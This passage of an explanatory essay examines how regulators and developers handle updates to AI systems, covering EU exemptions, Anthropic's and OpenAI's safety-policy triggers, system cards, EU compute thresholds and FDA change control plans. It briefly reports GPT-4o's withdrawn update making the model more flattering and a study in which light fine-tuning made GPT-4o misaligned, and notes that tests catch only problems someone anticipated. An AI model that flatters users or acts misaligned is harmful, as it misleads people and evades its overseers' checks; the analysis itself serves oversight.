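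Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless they change substantially afterwards. The website humanxai (2026) reports critics' concern that this encourages companies to release systems early. The exemption also favours frozen policies over ones refined after release. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay outside the rules as long as its provider doesn't substantially change it, but a major improvement, even one that makes the tool fairer, might bring it under them.

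### Developers' own rules for updates

General-purpose models don't normally need a regulator's approval before release in the United States or the EU. Their developers largely decide for themselves when an update needs new safety tests.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month trigger is useful because many small updates can add up to a large change even if none looks important alone. However, a developer that released a version every five hours would produce about 880 versions in that time.

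The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied to an updated model if the update might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards didn't address. Its examples included small updates that unexpectedly increase capability. A developer can recognise such an increase only by testing for it, so this rule works only if every update gets at least a short test.

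Both policies concern severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, so a model can become more flattering without getting any closer to their thresholds. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to announce small updates as well as large ones.

Developers report safety tests in documents called system cards, which usually accompany a named model. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model without giving it a new name. Later that month, after people had been using the update for weeks, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's system card that compared the new version's test results with those of the August version.

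Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues, for example, made GPT-4o misaligned with very little training for a model of its size.

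### How wide an approved range can be

Advance approval gets improvements to users sooner. Suppose the intensive-care program loses 1 point of accuracy per month as patients and equipment change, and its manufacturer retrains it every three months. If each version waits three months for approval, it is three months out of date at release and six months when the next version replaces it, so the average loss is 4.5 points. If the manufacturer can instead release each version after two weeks of testing under an approved plan, the average loss falls to 2 points.

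The manufacturer also has to set its pass marks before it sees any results. A company that has spent months on an update will be tempted to excuse a disappointing score, and an approved plan makes this much harder.

A finite list is the easiest range to specify. A manufacturer could submit several fixed policies with a rule for switching among them, and the regulator could examine every policy that patients might encounter. Fine-tuning produces policies that don't exist at the time of approval, so the regulator has to rely on the tests to reject the bad ones. Relying on tests is reasonable for a device with one function and a few known ways to fail.

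A general-purpose model has no such short list of tasks and failures. Training it to write better code may change how it answers medical questions, and the update would still pass if the plan tested only code. Adding tests helps only with problems someone thought to test for, as GPT-4o's update showed. A narrow range of permitted changes would exclude most useful updates, but if the range included any update that passes the tests, the regulator's approval would be only as reliable as those tests.

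The FDA faces this problem with medical devices built on generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate them. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that such devices often use another company's model, which may change after the device is on the market. A hospital's assistant could then behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. A change control plan can't easily cover an update that the manufacturer neither makes nor schedules. The manufacturer could insist on a fixed version of the model, but only while the supplier keeps it available.

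The FDA is considering evaluating these devices in roughly the way that doctors qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The comparison with doctors is weak for updates. A doctor who takes a course in one subject rarely becomes worse at another, so one qualification can last for years, but fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. Monitoring would catch some of these losses, but only after patients had encountered them.

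The objection is weaker for a general-purpose model in a narrow role. If a hospital uses one only to summarise patients' records, the manufacturer can specify the inputs, the output format and the errors that matter most, and can prevent the model from ordering drugs or sending messages. A plan for that product could be nearly as specific as the one for the intensive-care program. That plan would offer little assurance about the same model in a chat assistant that answers questions on any subject.
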